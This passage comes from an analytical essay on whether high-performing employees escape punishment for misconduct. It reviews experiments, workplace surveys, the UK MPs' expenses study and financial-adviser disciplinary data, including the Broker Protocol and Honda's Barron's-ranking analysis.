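In both versions the earlier offender was a star, so we also can't tell how much the star's performance mattered. Letting off an average employee might have helped Terry just as much. Participants may have thought it unfair to punish Terry for something the company had allowed, or they may have done what they thought the chief executive wanted. *Blame the shepherd not the sheep* (Bauman, Tost and Ong, 2016) examines a similar effect. According to Newswise's *UCI-led research shows employees can get away with unethical behavior*,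 the paper combines five studies, and its subtitle states that imitating high-ranking transgressors mitigates punishment. Its offenders copied someone of higher rank, whereas Terry and the star held the same job, so a precedent may reduce punishment even when the earlier offender isn't a star.

If leniency spreads this way, it could hide star immunity from researchers. Suppose Ruth's manager lets her off in March and then feels unable to dismiss Colin for the same thing in June. The company's records would show that it treated them equally, even though Colin would have lost his job if Ruth hadn't been let off first.

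### Colleagues and onlookers

Colleagues can also punish someone, for example by leaving them out of conversations and lunches. Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2016), in *I don't want to be near you, unless…*, found that unethical behaviour was associated with conflict between colleagues and, through that conflict, with ostracism. Both links were weaker for high performers. According to Eckert (2016), in *Supervisors, coworkers tolerate unethical behavior when production is good*, the three studies covered 1,040 people, including more than 300 pairs of supervisors and employees. The pattern held regardless of how ethical the organization's culture was.

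These surveys captured people's relationships with real colleagues, which a story about Chris cannot do, but the researchers could not assign people to be stars or to cheat. The high performers' misconduct may have been milder, or they may have been more pleasant in other ways. In The Irish Times' *Wake-up Call*, Greenbaum and Quade themselves describe the contrast as one between high and low performers, so part of it may again reflect impatience with people who do little work.

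They argue there that ostracism matters because colleagues can use it to discourage misconduct that nobody reports. If Ruth's colleagues keep inviting her to lunch, she loses one reason to stop. But we can't infer from the invitations whether they would report her. Someone can be friendly to Ruth every day and still send the auditors an anonymous tip, or avoid her for years without telling anyone why.

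Later work by Quade and Greenbaum suggests that colleagues do not always tolerate an unethical star. Keller Center's *The Risks of Ethical Behavior* explains that employees who think they are more ethical than a colleague feel more negative about that person when he or she also outperforms them. Baylor University's *Feelings of Ethical Superiority Can Lead to Workplace Ostracism, Social Undermining* links such comparisons to undermining and ostracism, which high performers seemed to avoid in the earlier studies.

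The two sets of findings conflict as general claims about how people treat unethical stars, but they are easier to reconcile if the reaction depends on who is judging. Someone in another department may see Ruth as a person who keeps the company in business, while Colin, who files honest claims and still comes second every quarter, may see her as a cheat who has beaten him. Averaging across everyone at the company could then hide strong resentment among her closest rivals.

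Employees may also blame the manager who lets someone off. Marie Mitchell and colleagues found that people who saw a leader go easy on misconduct thought the leniency unfair, felt contempt and wanted to punish the leader, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The limits of leniency* (2024). HR Dive reports that the researchers ran three experiments. Onlookers were more forgiving when the offender was in personal distress, because they felt compassion.

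Mitchell's findings concern leniency in general, so they don't establish how onlookers react when the offender is a star. But the exception she found wouldn't help Ruth's manager much. If he explained that Colin's wife was in hospital when Colin padded a claim, the team might understand. They would probably be less sympathetic if he said that Ruth was about to close a big sale. A manager who spares a star may therefore keep her sales but lose some of his authority over everyone else. Experiments that end with the manager's decision about the offender don't measure that loss.

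### High rank is different from high performance

Ruth sells more than her colleagues but has no authority over them. Much of the evidence against star immunity concerns people with high rank or social standing, who may or may not be good at their jobs.

Karelaia and Keck (2013), in *When deviant leaders are punished more than non-leaders*, report four studies of how rank affects punishment. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Deviant Leaders*, participants in the first two acted as personnel consultants and recommended punishments for a senior executive and a staff assistant. The offences ranged from being late for meetings to sexually harassing co-workers, and the second study varied the harm while keeping the type of act the same. Participants punished the assistant more for minor offences and the executive more for severe ones. In the other two studies, run in a laboratory, participants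 could punish a team leader or an ordinary member whose behaviour they had observed, and the pattern was the same.

The fourth study also tested why people punish leaders more harshly for severe offences. When the researchers told participants that the leader had no extra responsibilities, the extra punishment disappeared. This suggests that people punish a leader more because they feel the leader has betrayed a duty. Ruth has the same duty to the company as every other employee, so we shouldn't expect this penalty to apply to her in the same way.

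Justice and colleagues' first experiment helps separate rank from performance because Chris was a team leader in every version. Participants expected milder discipline for the better performer, and even at $5,000 the average prediction favoured the star. This doesn't directly contradict Karelaia and Keck, who defined severity by the harm done to others. A large jewellery bill costs the company money, but it may not strike people as severe in the way harassment does.

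Coaches in professional ice hockey also seem to distinguish small offences from large ones. Wakeman, Yang and Moore (2025), in *A (Bounded) Preference for Rule Breakers*, studied six seasons of the National Hockey League and found that coaches chose to play rule breakers more often than players who followed the rules, even though rule breaking may hurt a team's chance of winning. The preference held for minor rule breaking but not for major, and it reversed for extreme rule breaking. Unlike the questionnaire answers, these decisions had real consequences. But they show coaches favouring players who break rules, which is different from excusing players because they are good.

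In two studies reported in *The higher they are, the harder they fall* (Fragale, Rosen and colleagues, 2009), observers thought that high-status wrongdoers had acted more intentionally than low-status people who did the same thing, and recommended more severe punishment for them. This is more direct evidence against the idea that admiration protects people. If esteem worked like a halo, these observers, who had nothing to gain from sparing anyone, should have been more inclined to believe that the high-status people had made an innocent mistake.

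Fragale and colleagues' result also appears to conflict with Karelaia and Keck's finding that people go easier on leaders for minor offences. Some of the disagreement may arise because status can come from several sources. *Fall from Grace*, a paper that tries to reconcile the conflicting findings, distinguishes dominance, which people gain by intimidating others, from prestige, which others grant freely out of respect for skill. It proposes that people punish the dominant more harshly. A salesperson whom colleagues admire for her results would have prestige, so she might escape a penalty that a feared executive would not.

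Some evidence suggests that ability protects people even when they hold high rank. Shapiro, Boss and colleagues (2011), in *When are transgressing leaders punitively judged?*, asked 162 full-time employees about leaders who had done something wrong, and found that they judged leaders less punitively if they thought them able and inspiring. The direction of influence is uncertain, since an employee who has forgiven a leader may also rate that leader's ability more generously.

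A British scandal allowed researchers to study rank outside the laboratory. In May 2009 the Daily Telegraph began publishing details of MPs' expenses, and it eventually posted images of every claim from about the previous four years online. An official audit led by Sir Thomas Legg then determined how much each member should repay. *Falls from Grace and the Hazards of High Status* (Graffin, Bundy and colleagues, 2013) used the audit to measure the misconduct of 644 members, 54% of whom Legg asked to repay something. Because the newspaper exposed everyone's claims, unequal checking was a much smaller problem than in most records of misconduct.

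The researchers measured status by official honours, such as knighthoods, and by whether a member sat on the front bench with the party leadership. High-status members were no more likely to have abused the system, but the press and voters were more likely to target them over inappropriate claims. Among members with high levels of such claims, those with high status were more likely to leave Parliament through resignation, retirement or defeat at the 2010 election. High-status members not implicated in the scandal were far more likely to stay than ordinary members.

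Graffin and colleagues also give figures for chief executives, whose awards from business magazines are closer to a measure of star performance. Of 100 randomly chosen executives without an award, 8% later lost their jobs involuntarily, faced an indictment or led their companies into bankruptcy. Of the 28 who had won at least five awards, eight (about 29%) did. But these figures don't compare people who did the same thing, and the winners may have taken bigger risks. Executives with one or two awards also had one of these outcomes slightly less often than those with none.

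None of these cases shows what would happen to Ruth. The prominent British members had knighthoods or front-bench seats rather than sales records, and voters could replace a member the same day they removed one. Ruth's manager would have to replace a third of his team's revenue, if that is what she brings in, and no newspaper would have printed her receipts before he decided.

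## Do financial firms keep and rehire top advisers after misconduct?

Public records of American financial advisers show who actually kept a job after misconduct, which questionnaires about imaginary offenders can't do. Like Ruth, these advisers bring in revenue that their employers could lose along with them. About half of advisers with new misconduct disclosures have left their firm by the following year, and other firms soon hire many of them. It is less clear whether top advisers get off more lightly. In the most direct test, advisers who later reached a national ranking had a large advantage over their peers, but it disappeared once they were on the list. The way the researcher identified these advisers could have produced this whole pattern.

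### What happens to 100 offenders

Egan and colleagues studied the whole industry using about 8 million observations, each covering one adviser in one year. They checked whether advisers with a new misconduct disclosure still worked at the same firm the next year, and compared them with colleagues in the same firm, county and year. This comparison can't account for every difference between people in the same office, such as one adviser earning the firm ten times as much as another.

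Of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, 52 are still at their firm the next year, 21 have joined another firm and 27 have left the industry. In an ordinary year, about 9 in 100 advisers leave the industry.

| Next year | New misconduct | No recent misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52 | 81 |
| At another firm | 21 | 10 |
| Out of the industry | 27 | 9 |

Economists call any departure a separation, so the 48 separations after misconduct include both dismissals and voluntary departures.

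The old employer imposes most of the penalty. Misconduct raises the share of advisers who leave their firm from 19% to 48%, but those who leave find new jobs nearly as often as other departing advisers (44%, compared with roughly half). The comparison of how often they find new jobs is rough, since an adviser with a clean record may leave only because another firm has made an offer, or may be retiring. Egan and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that closed, where every adviser had to find another job regardless of their record, and found similar results.

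Offenders who find new jobs spend longer between jobs than other advisers. The firms that hire them pay less and have fewer followers on a professional networking site, which the economists used to measure how desirable a firm is. Those firms also employ more people with misconduct records, and the firms that hire the most offenders are less likely to dismiss an adviser for new misconduct. So an adviser who loses a job for misleading clients may end up at a firm that is less likely to dismiss them for doing it again. Between a quarter and a third of advisers with misconduct records are repeat offenders. Past offenders are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same place at the same time.

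Firms seem to consider how serious the misconduct was, because advisers are more likely to lose their jobs when the damages are larger. The median settlement was $40,000 and the mean was $550,000, so a few very large settlements raise the mean. Advisers with very rich clients will tend to produce these large settlements, so if firms applied one standard to everybody, we might expect those advisers to lose their jobs more often per offence than their colleagues.

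But these figures are averages for all offenders and don't separate out top earners. The 52 who stayed may have been their firms' best producers, or they may have had the smallest settlements. Since half of offenders lose their jobs, firms clearly don't ignore misconduct in general. To find star immunity in these records, a researcher would have to show that top advisers keep their jobs after misconduct more often than other offenders do.

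### Future stars and established ones

In the working paper *Career Incentives, Risk-Taking, and Sorting Dynamics*, Honda (2025) identifies top advisers from an annual ranking in Barron's, an American financial newspaper. The ranking covered 100 advisers from 2004, 1,000 from 2009 and 1,200 from 2014. Anyone ranked at least once counts as a top adviser. Honda matches the lists to FINRA's records for 2000 to 2018, so he can also see what these advisers did before Barron's ranked them. On average, they and their teams manage more than $1 billion of clients' money.

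Before they were ranked, top advisers had more customer disputes than colleagues in the same office with the same licences and experience. They were about 2.5 times as likely to have a dispute that ended with a payment to the customer, and about 4.5 times as likely to have one that ended without payment. The gap was negligible in the first five years of their careers and widest in the next five, when they were about seven times as likely to have a dispute that ended without payment. An earlier version of the paper, *Career Concerns, Risk-Taking, and Upward Mobility in the Financial Services Industry* (Honda, 2020), notes that disputes may grow in proportion to an adviser's number of clients, so the exposure problem applies here too.

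Honda then estimates how much a disclosure raises the chance that an adviser will leave the firm by the end of the next year. For this test he counts customer disputes that ended in payment and final actions by regulators. In percentage points, the estimate has the form:

extra chance of leaving = b + c × T + d × T × R

Here T is 1 for anyone who ever reaches the ranking and 0 for everyone else, and R is 1 once that person has reached it. With the fullest set of controls, b is 11.81, c is −9.48 and d is 9.34. A disclosure therefore raises the chance of leaving by 11.8 percentage points for advisers who never reach the ranking, 2.3 points for those who will reach it later, and 11.7 points for those who have already reached it.

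Top advisers are also slightly less likely to leave when they have no disclosure. If we start from the average leaving rate of 17%, Honda's estimates imply the following rates:

| Adviser | Leaves without a disclosure | Leaves after a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17% | 29% |
| Top adviser, before the ranking | 14% | 16% |
| Top adviser, after the ranking | 14% | 26% |

Honda concludes that future top advisers were over 50% less likely than their peers to leave after a disclosure. He seems to have divided the 9.5-point discount by the average leaving rate of 17%. Comparing the leaving rates after a disclosure, 16% for future top advisers and 29% for their peers, gives a reduction of about 44%, which is still large. The discount has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even though top advisers had disclosures of this kind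 in fewer than 800 of their 46,553 adviser-years.

The discount almost disappears for advisers already in Barron's, even though they fit the definition of a star better than advisers who will get there in eight years, because their high output has lasted and is widely visible. Taken at face value, Honda's results suggest that firms protect rising advisers but stop at about the time they become famous.

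Honda suggests that publicity is the reason. Once advisers are public figures, investors look at their records more closely, and a disclosure may do more damage to the firm that keeps them. A study of the same ranking, Gerken and Momeni's *Third Party Quality Certification in the Market for Financial Advice*, gives this some support. It compared advisers who narrowly made the Top 100 with advisers in the same state who narrowly missed it. Those who made the list attracted more money and more accounts, and were afterwards less likely to engage in misconduct, as we would expect if fame gave them more to lose. But Gerken and Momeni could observe only recorded misconduct, and clients may be slower to complain about an adviser whom a newspaper has just praised.

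Established stars may also leave by choice. An adviser with a billion dollars of clients' money and a new disclosure can resign before the firm acts, and may take the client list under the Broker Protocol, a 2004 agreement among brokerage firms. Honda's data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. Firms could therefore be treating established stars and average advisers quite differently even though their separation rates are similar, at 26% and 29%.

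Honda's evidence on rehiring is weaker. He doesn't compare the chances of finding another job, because many average advisers leave the industry while top advisers, especially before the ranking, nearly always find a new position. He looks instead at the size of the new firm among advisers who moved. With the fullest controls, his estimates imply that an average adviser with a disclosure joins a firm with about a quarter fewer advisers and less than half the assets, compared with the firm a similar adviser without a disclosure would join. Future top advisers did not suffer the penalty in assets, but their penalty in number of advisers was not measurably different from anyone else's. Because these results leave out everyone who failed to find a job, they don't show whether misconduct harms a star's chances of rehiring less than an average adviser's.

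### Would a dismissal keep someone off the list?

Honda defines future stars as advisers who later appeared on a Barron's list. This could produce the discount even if firms treated everyone alike. An adviser who loses a job at 30 and leaves the industry will probably never make the list, so Honda's data will class that person as average, however talented. The future stars are therefore disproportionately advisers whose firms kept them.

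Suppose 2,000 equally promising young advisers each have a new disclosure. Their firms treat them exactly like average advisers, so 29% (580) leave and 1,420 stay. If 10% of those who stay eventually reach the ranking, but only 5% of those who leave do, the ranking will include 142 who stayed and 29 who left. Only 17% of these 171 ranked advisers left after their disclosure. This is almost the same as the 16% implied by Honda's estimates, even though the firms in the example gave no one special treatment.

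I have assumed that leaving after a misconduct disclosure halves an adviser's chance of reaching the ranking. Nobody has measured this effect, but the assumption is not extreme. Egan and colleagues found that more than half of the advisers who lose their jobs after misconduct do not find another one in the industry within a year. The assumption also requires that leaving without a disclosure does much less harm to a career, because future top advisers leave only slightly less often than others in ordinary years. This is plausible, since people with clean records often leave for a better job.

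Selection would also explain why the discount disappears once advisers are ranked. Honda counts anyone who has appeared in Barron's ranking as a top adviser, even if their firm dismisses them the following week, so a later dismissal can no longer move them into the average group.

Comparing advisers with equal experience doesn't solve the problem. A future star and an average colleague may both have eight years in the industry, but we already know the future star's career will survive whatever happens in the ninth.

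The ranking may filter people in other ways. Advisers have to apply for it, and Honda lists compliance records among the criteria that such rankings use. Advisers with the worst disclosures may therefore be missing from the list even if their firms kept them, which would leave future stars with relatively mild cases. It is uncertain how strict this filter is. Among advisers already in the wider ranking, Gerken and Momeni found that those with misconduct in the previous year were about 11 percentage points more likely to be in the Top 100, after controlling for the assets they managed. The difference fell below three points when they compared each adviser with the same adviser in other years, and to almost nothing when they also controlled for the firm and for conditions in each state and year. Recent misconduct apparently did little to keep ranked advisers out of the Top 100, but these results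 are weak evidence about who failed to get into the wider ranking.

Selection could therefore explain Honda's result, but managers may instead have kept these advisers because they were already bringing in clients, which managers can often see early in a career. A better test would measure each adviser's output in the year of the disclosure and then track all of them, including those who never became well known. If high producers still kept their jobs more often after similar offences, selection into a later ranking could not be the cause.

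### When the disclosure is itself a dismissal

In research on gender, the results can depend heavily on which disclosures a researcher counts. In *When Harry Fired Sally*, Egan and colleagues concluded that firms punish women more harshly than men for misconduct. PLANADVISER's *Report Calls Out Gender Disparity in Treatment of Adviser Wrongdoing* gives the rates of job loss as 55% for women and 46% for men. One possible explanation was that women brought in less money, so firms lost less by firing them. Star immunity would then explain the gender gap. But Egan and colleagues measured productivity by the assets an adviser manages and found that women were as productive as men overall. Men were also more than twice as likely to offend again.

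Honda (2025), in *Financial Adviser Misconduct and Labor Market Penalties*, questions whether the gender gap exists. One of the six kinds of disclosure that count as misconduct is "employment separation after allegations", meaning the adviser resigned or was fired after an accusation of wrongdoing such as fraud. By definition, everyone with this disclosure has left a firm. If it makes up more of women's misconduct than of men's, women will seem to lose their jobs more often even when firms treat men and women the same.

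Honda's figures suggest that misconduct disclosures are more likely to involve a separation for women than for men. In an average year between 2008 and 2018, 0.71% of men had a misconduct disclosure and 0.23% had one that recorded a separation. For women, the figures were 0.32% and 0.15%. About a third of the men with a disclosure had one that recorded a separation, compared with nearly half of the women.

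If every adviser with a separation disclosure leaves, and 20% of the others with misconduct leave regardless of sex, the total is about 46% for men (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.20) and 58% for women (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.20). That gap is at least as large as the one PLANADVISER reports, even though the calculation assumes firms treat men and women with the same kind of disclosure alike.

When Honda left out the separation disclosures, the gender gap in punishment was no longer statistically significant. But non-white advisers were still about 24% more likely than white advisers to leave their firms after a disclosure.

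However, leaving those disclosures out is open to a serious objection, because dismissing someone after an accusation is itself the kind of discipline under study. If a firm hears similar accusations against a man and a woman, dismisses her and drops the matter with him, only she gets a public disclosure. Researchers who count that disclosure will find that she left, which is true of everyone with such a disclosure, but those who leave it out will miss the unfair decision. Honda's result shows that the original estimate mixes two things, but it doesn't prove that firms treat men and women equally when they first hear an accusation.

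The same applies to stars, and Honda's test of top advisers also leaves out separation disclosures. If Ruth were an adviser and her firm ignored a colleague's complaint about her, she would have no disclosure, while Colin's dismissal over a similar complaint would go on his record. To see the difference, researchers would need the firm's internal list of accusations, including those it decided not to pursue.

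In an average year, 1.51% of top advisers had a dispute in which the customer received money, compared with 0.35% of average advisers. But only 0.12% of top advisers had a separation after allegations, compared with 0.15% of average advisers. Separations after allegations were therefore about 8% as common as paid disputes among top advisers and 43% as common among average advisers. These raw totals look suspicious, and firms may have been protecting top advisers from internal accusations. But top advisers also have more customers who can complain, which raises the number of disputes without making fraud more likely. Selection matters too, because an adviser dismissed for fraud early in their career may have lost the chance to appear in Barron's.

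The finding that half of offenders lose their jobs also depends on which disclosures are counted. The 48% includes people whose disclosure recorded their departure. When Honda counts only paid disputes and regulators' actions, about 29% of average advisers leave. The two estimates cover different periods, but they suggest that an ordinary adviser whose firm pays to settle a customer's complaint will probably still work there the next year. A firm that keeps a top adviser after a settlement may therefore be treating that adviser like most others.

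### What keeping an offender costs a firm

A firm that keeps an offender may lose other employees. Gelman and Shoham, in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers’ Decisions* (2026), studied what advisers with no misconduct on record did after colleagues at their firm committed misconduct. They call these advisers "honest", although some may just not have been caught. Using data from 2004 to 2019, they compared how honest advisers and past offenders responded to a rise in misconduct at the same firm.

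Honest advisers were more likely to leave after such a rise. In a firm of 100 advisers, five extra cases in a year would raise an honest adviser's chance of leaving by about 2.4 percentage points more than a past offender's, from an average rate of about 17%. With around 90 honest advisers, that is roughly two extra departures. The effect was much larger when the offender stayed than when the firm got rid of them. It was also clearer when the offender was a longer-serving adviser, whom more clients would know.

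Gelman and Shoham think that honest advisers leave to protect their reputations. As evidence, they found larger effects when the misconduct happened nearby or a trade magazine had covered it. Honest advisers also left when the misconduct occurred at their firm but outside their county, which makes it less likely that they were only escaping unpleasant colleagues. Firms with a lot of misconduct may have other troubles that drive people away, so Gelman and Shoham also used a change in regulation. Earlier research had found that misconduct increased at midsize advisory firms after oversight moved from the federal regulator to the states. Honest advisers became more likely to leave those firms after the change, although one version of the estimate was not statistically significant.

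Honest advisers who left a firm after misconduct there tended to join firms with less misconduct. Their new firms did not clearly differ in revenue or in whether they employed someone from Barron's Top 100. In counties with more of these departures, tolerant firms hired more people with misconduct records. This adds to Egan and colleagues' account of rehiring. Tolerant firms attract offenders and also drive honest advisers away, and both effects raise the share of offenders on their staff.

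Gelman and Shoham did not separate top earners from other offenders, so we don't know whether colleagues leave when a firm keeps its best producer after misconduct. They might object more, or they might stay because the star's clients pay for the office. Either way, a manager deciding whether to keep a star has to weigh the star's revenue against the possible loss of a few ordinary advisers, and a big enough star could easily be worth more to the firm than all of them.

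Publicity can make firms less tolerant of misconduct. In 2016, Egan and colleagues published a list of firms ranked by the share of their advisers with misconduct records. InvestmentNews' *Study* reported shares of 13.74% at Raymond James Financial and 0.88% at Goldman Sachs, though firms that serve ordinary households tend to have more misconduct than others. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Naming and Shaming Discourages Advisor Misconduct* (2025), the researchers later found that misconduct rates had fallen at the 20 firms they had named.

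Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because firms picked for unusually bad figures tend to look a little better when measured again. If publicity did cause the fall, that would fit Honda's suggestion that firms become less willing to keep an offender when outsiders are watching. But a firm can improve its average by dismissing its lowest-earning offenders while keeping the highest-earning ones.

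## Are high performers spared by misjudgement or by self-interest?

The records of financial advisers show who stayed and who left after misconduct, but not why. A manager who keeps Ruth after the hotel bill may believe she is honest, or he may know she cheated and want her sales. The best evidence for self-interest comes from the Broker Protocol, which changed how much a firm could lose by dismissing an adviser but didn't change anyone's opinion of that adviser. This evidence concerns ordinary advisers rather than stars. Psychologists have also described a third possibility, in which people recognize the offence, gain nothing from the offender and forgive anyway.

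### When it pays to keep an offender

Mitchell and Wood's model of discipline allows for both misjudgement and self-interest. The manager first decides what caused the behaviour, and a halo would affect that judgement. As Justice and colleagues describe the model, the manager then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each response, and self-interest would affect this second step.

The second step can be written as a simple rule. A firm that cares only about profit will keep an offender when:

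V > p × L + D

Here V is the profit the firm would lose by dismissing the offender, p is the chance of another offence, L is what that offence would cost the firm, and D is the cost of weaker discipline among everyone else.

Suppose Ruth's customers bring in $600,000 of profit a year and Colin's bring in $100,000, and that 40% of either one's customers would leave with them. Dismissing Ruth would cost the firm $240,000, and dismissing Colin would cost $40,000. If kept, each has a 30% chance of committing another offence that would cost $100,000, which is an expected cost of $30,000. Letting either of them off would cost another $50,000, because colleagues would start padding their own claims. Keeping either one would therefore cost $80,000, which is less than the cost of dismissing Ruth but more than the cost of dismissing Colin. The firm keeps her and dismisses him, although it considers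 them equally dishonest.

Under this rule, a firm should sometimes dismiss a star. If another offence would cost $1 million, keeping either employee would cost $350,000, and the firm should dismiss both. Sparing a star may also weaken discipline more than sparing someone else, because more people notice what happens to her. If sparing Ruth led to $250,000 of extra cheating by colleagues, the firm would lose money by keeping her even in the first example.

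A halo would work through p. Imagine a third salesperson, whose dismissal would cost the firm $70,000. With a 30% chance of another offence, keeping him costs $80,000, so the firm should let him go. But if his manager thinks so well of him that he puts the chance at 10%, the cost seems to be only $60,000 and he stays. The firm loses money by this decision, whereas it made money by keeping Ruth in the first example. (A profitable decision can still be a bad one, since the firm has no reason to count harm to customers that it never has to pay for.)

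### The manager's bonus

The manager who decides about Ruth may gain from keeping her even when the firm loses. In the version where another offence would cost $1 million, the firm would lose $240,000 by dismissing her and can expect to lose $350,000 by keeping her, so it should dismiss her.

Ruth's manager gets a bonus of 5% of his team's profit, so dismissing her would cost him $12,000. If he keeps her and she offends again, the legal department pays, and his superiors have perhaps a one in ten chance of blaming him and withholding $100,000 of his pay. With a 0.3 chance that she offends again, his expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $3,000. The damage to discipline is spread across the whole company, so suppose his share is $1,000. Keeping Ruth then costs him $4,000 and saves him $12,000, though it leaves the firm $110,000 worse off on average.

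The firm could correct this by also deducting 5% of the costs from his bonus. Keeping her would then cost him $17,500, and his interests would match the firm's. But this is hard to do, because the firm may not discover the next offence until years later, after he has spent the bonus and changed jobs.

According to Justice and colleagues, Bellizzi speculated that sales managers went easy on top sellers because the managers knew from experience that they would share in the proceeds. Justice and colleagues' own experiment used a story in which only the star raised the manager's bonus, so it can't show whether participants expected leniency because of the star's performance or because of the money.

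### What happened when advisers could take their clients

To separate misjudgement from self-interest, researchers need a case in which the possible loss changes but the overseer's opinion of the employee doesn't. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021), in *Unlocking clients*, found one in the Broker Protocol. Brokerage firms often use contracts that restrict departing advisers from competing with them or soliciting their clients. Under the Protocol, an adviser who moves between two member firms can take clients' names and contact details without fear of a lawsuit. Three large firms started the agreement in 2004, and more than 1,500 firms had joined at different times by the end of 2016.

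When a firm joins, its advisers can threaten much more credibly to leave with their clients, but its managers learn nothing new about anyone's honesty. If the managers then become more lenient, the halo effect can't easily explain the change.

Public records don't show how much money each adviser manages, so Gurun and colleagues compared changes in firms' total assets with the number of advisers who came and went. Firms lost far more assets when an adviser moved from one member firm to another than when an adviser made a move the Protocol didn't cover. They estimate from the difference that an adviser who is free to take clients takes about 40% of their assets, and they regard this as a lower bound.

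Advisers acted as if the client lists mattered. After their firm joined the Protocol, they were no more likely overall to leave for a competitor, but their chance of moving to another member firm rose by about 50%. In late 2017 two large firms, Morgan Stanley and UBS, announced they were withdrawing. On UBS's last day as a member, 94 advisers left, almost 10% of its departures for the year. Morgan Stanley lost 62 on its last day. Only two of these 156 advisers went to firms outside the Protocol.

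Gurun and colleagues also found that before firms with at least 100 advisers joined, misconduct raised an adviser's chance of dismissal by about 23%. After the firms joined, an adviser with new misconduct was effectively no more likely to lose the job than one without.

The 23% is a relative increase, with the annual chance of dismissal rising from about 2.8% to 3.4%. Both figures are far below the 48% of offenders who left their firms in Egan and colleagues' data. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies count. Gurun and colleagues count advisers as fired only if they spent more than 90 days out of work and then joined another firm, on the assumption that few people would choose to be unemployed for so long. This excludes offenders who never returned to the industry and those who found a job within a month.

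There is another possible explanation because of this way of counting. Member firms might force out as many offenders as before, while competitors that can now win those offenders' clients hire them within weeks. Those offenders would no longer count as fired, so member firms would look more lenient than they were. For this to explain the result, quicker rehiring would have to affect the measure much more for offenders than for advisers without misconduct, for whom joining had only a small and uncertain effect. That is possible, because more of the offenders' departures are involuntary.

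### Firms that join for a reason

Firms chose when to join, which is another reason for caution. Many small firms seem to have joined to recruit. In their first year as members, they gained over 8% more advisers from competitors than they had before. A firm that wanted to expand aggressively might join the Protocol and relax its discipline in the same year, without either change causing the other.

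To address this, Gurun and colleagues compare each branch with itself before and after the firm joined, which removes permanent differences between branches. They also compare advisers with others in the same county and year, which removes the effects of the local economy. Finally, they repeat the analysis for large firms only, where an individual adviser is unlikely to have influenced the decision to join.

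The paper's best check uses differences between state laws. A firm joins the Protocol on behalf of all its branches, but courts in some states don't enforce agreements that stop employees from moving to a competitor, so joining should change less there. If leniency came from an aggressive new strategy, it should appear in every state. Joining removed the penalty for misconduct in states that enforced such agreements. In the other states, misconduct had no clear effect on dismissal before or after the firm joined, as we would expect if advisers there could always threaten to take their clients. The difference between the two groups of states was statistically significant among all firms, but not among large firms alone.

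This is fairly good evidence that firms punish less when punishment would cost them more. But it concerns the average adviser, and Gurun and colleagues did not compare advisers who manage a lot of money with those who manage little. We can only infer that firms that become reluctant to dismiss an ordinary adviser who might leave with 40% of the clients would be even more reluctant to dismiss one with ten times the assets.

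### More misconduct or fewer complaints?

Laxer discipline should lead to more misconduct if advisers notice it. Gurun and colleagues found that advisers at large firms became about 40% more likely to engage in misconduct after their firm joined the agreement. But Clifford and Gerken (2021), in *Property Rights to Client Relationships and Financial Advisor Incentives*, studied the same agreement and concluded that advisers whose firms joined had fewer customer complaints. An earlier version, *Investment in Human Capital and Labor Mobility* (2019), put the fall in customer disputes at 0.29 percentage points a year, or 42%.

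Clifford and Gerken argue that people look after what they own. Before the Protocol, an adviser who spent years winning a client's trust was building an asset for the firm. Afterwards, he could take that asset with him when he left. They mention research showing that carpenters were generally more careful with their own tools than with the firm's. Advisers at member firms became more likely to earn a licence that lets them charge a regular fee instead of commissions.

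The study's comparison is similar to the other one but, oddly, leads to the opposite answer. One example is a pair of offices in Raleigh, North Carolina, that are less than 400 feet apart and probably compete for the same clients. One belongs to UBS, which joined in 2004, and the other to Edward Jones, which had not joined when the data ended. The test is whether the UBS adviser's conduct changed relative to the Edward Jones adviser's.

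The two teams count different things. Clifford and Gerken's main measure covers customer disputes, and Gurun and colleagues say it includes pending and unsuccessful complaints. Gurun and colleagues count only the six kinds of disclosure that Egan and colleagues treat as misconduct. When they counted all complaints instead, they found no significant change. So the definition accounts for some of the disagreement but not all. Clifford and Gerken also found a fall on a broader measure that included criminal charges, terminations and regulatory actions.

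The studies also cover different years. Clifford and Gerken start in 1999, so their data include the period when the three founding firms joined, in 2004, with more than 57,000 advisers. Gurun and colleagues start at the end of 2007, because FINRA's public database removes people ten years after they leave the industry and may therefore omit earlier offenders. If Clifford and Gerken's data have the same gap, it probably doesn't explain their result, since missing offenders would make the early years look too clean and hide a later improvement. But the founders may have had a different motive for joining. They wanted to spend less on lawsuits, whereas many of the small firms that came later wanted to recruit, so joining could have improved conduct at the founders and worsened it at the small firms.

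The most technical difference may be the most important. In *Discussion of "Unlocking Clients"* (2019), the finance professor Jonathan Reuter points out that the evidence of more misconduct is strongest when Gurun and colleagues compare each adviser's record across years, and weakest when they instead control for the adviser's past misconduct. The 40% comes from the first analysis, which does not control for the firm, so an adviser who moved from a strict firm to a lax member firm could contribute to the apparent effect of joining. When Gurun and colleagues compare each branch with itself over time, the increase at large firms is closer to 28% and could more easily be due to chance.

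Clifford and Gerken avoid this problem in one version of their analysis, which uses only advisers who were already at a firm when it joined and who stayed. Those advisers' disputes still fell by 0.27 points a year. However, the paper's estimate isn't very stable either. Reuter quotes an earlier draft in which the fall was 20% rather than 42%.

It is therefore unclear whether clients were better or worse off. The question about leniency also remains open, because Clifford and Gerken did not test whether firms became less willing to dismiss offenders. Once advisers could keep their clients, most may have treated them better, while firms may have gone easier on the few who still misbehaved. Complaints could also fall without better conduct, since a client who would follow an adviser to another firm may be slow to suspect misconduct.

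### Productive workers who do damage

The rule for keeping an offender depends on how much the offender actually earns for the firm, which managers can easily overestimate. In *Toxic Workers*, Housman and Minor studied more than 50,000 workers, including some who had been fired for serious misconduct such as fraud or harassment. These "toxic" workers tended to be more productive than their colleagues. Palmquist explains in *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company* that they finished tasks faster, but their advantage was in quantity rather than quality.

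Toxic workers' misconduct cost their employers more than exceptional work would have earned. According to the Harvard Gazette (2015), a worker in the top 1% saves a company $5,303 through higher output, while avoiding a toxic worker saves $12,489. The second figure excludes lawsuits, regulators' penalties and the effects of low morale on productivity. If we simply subtract the first figure from the second, a toxic worker in the top 1% leaves the company $7,186 worse off than an average worker would.

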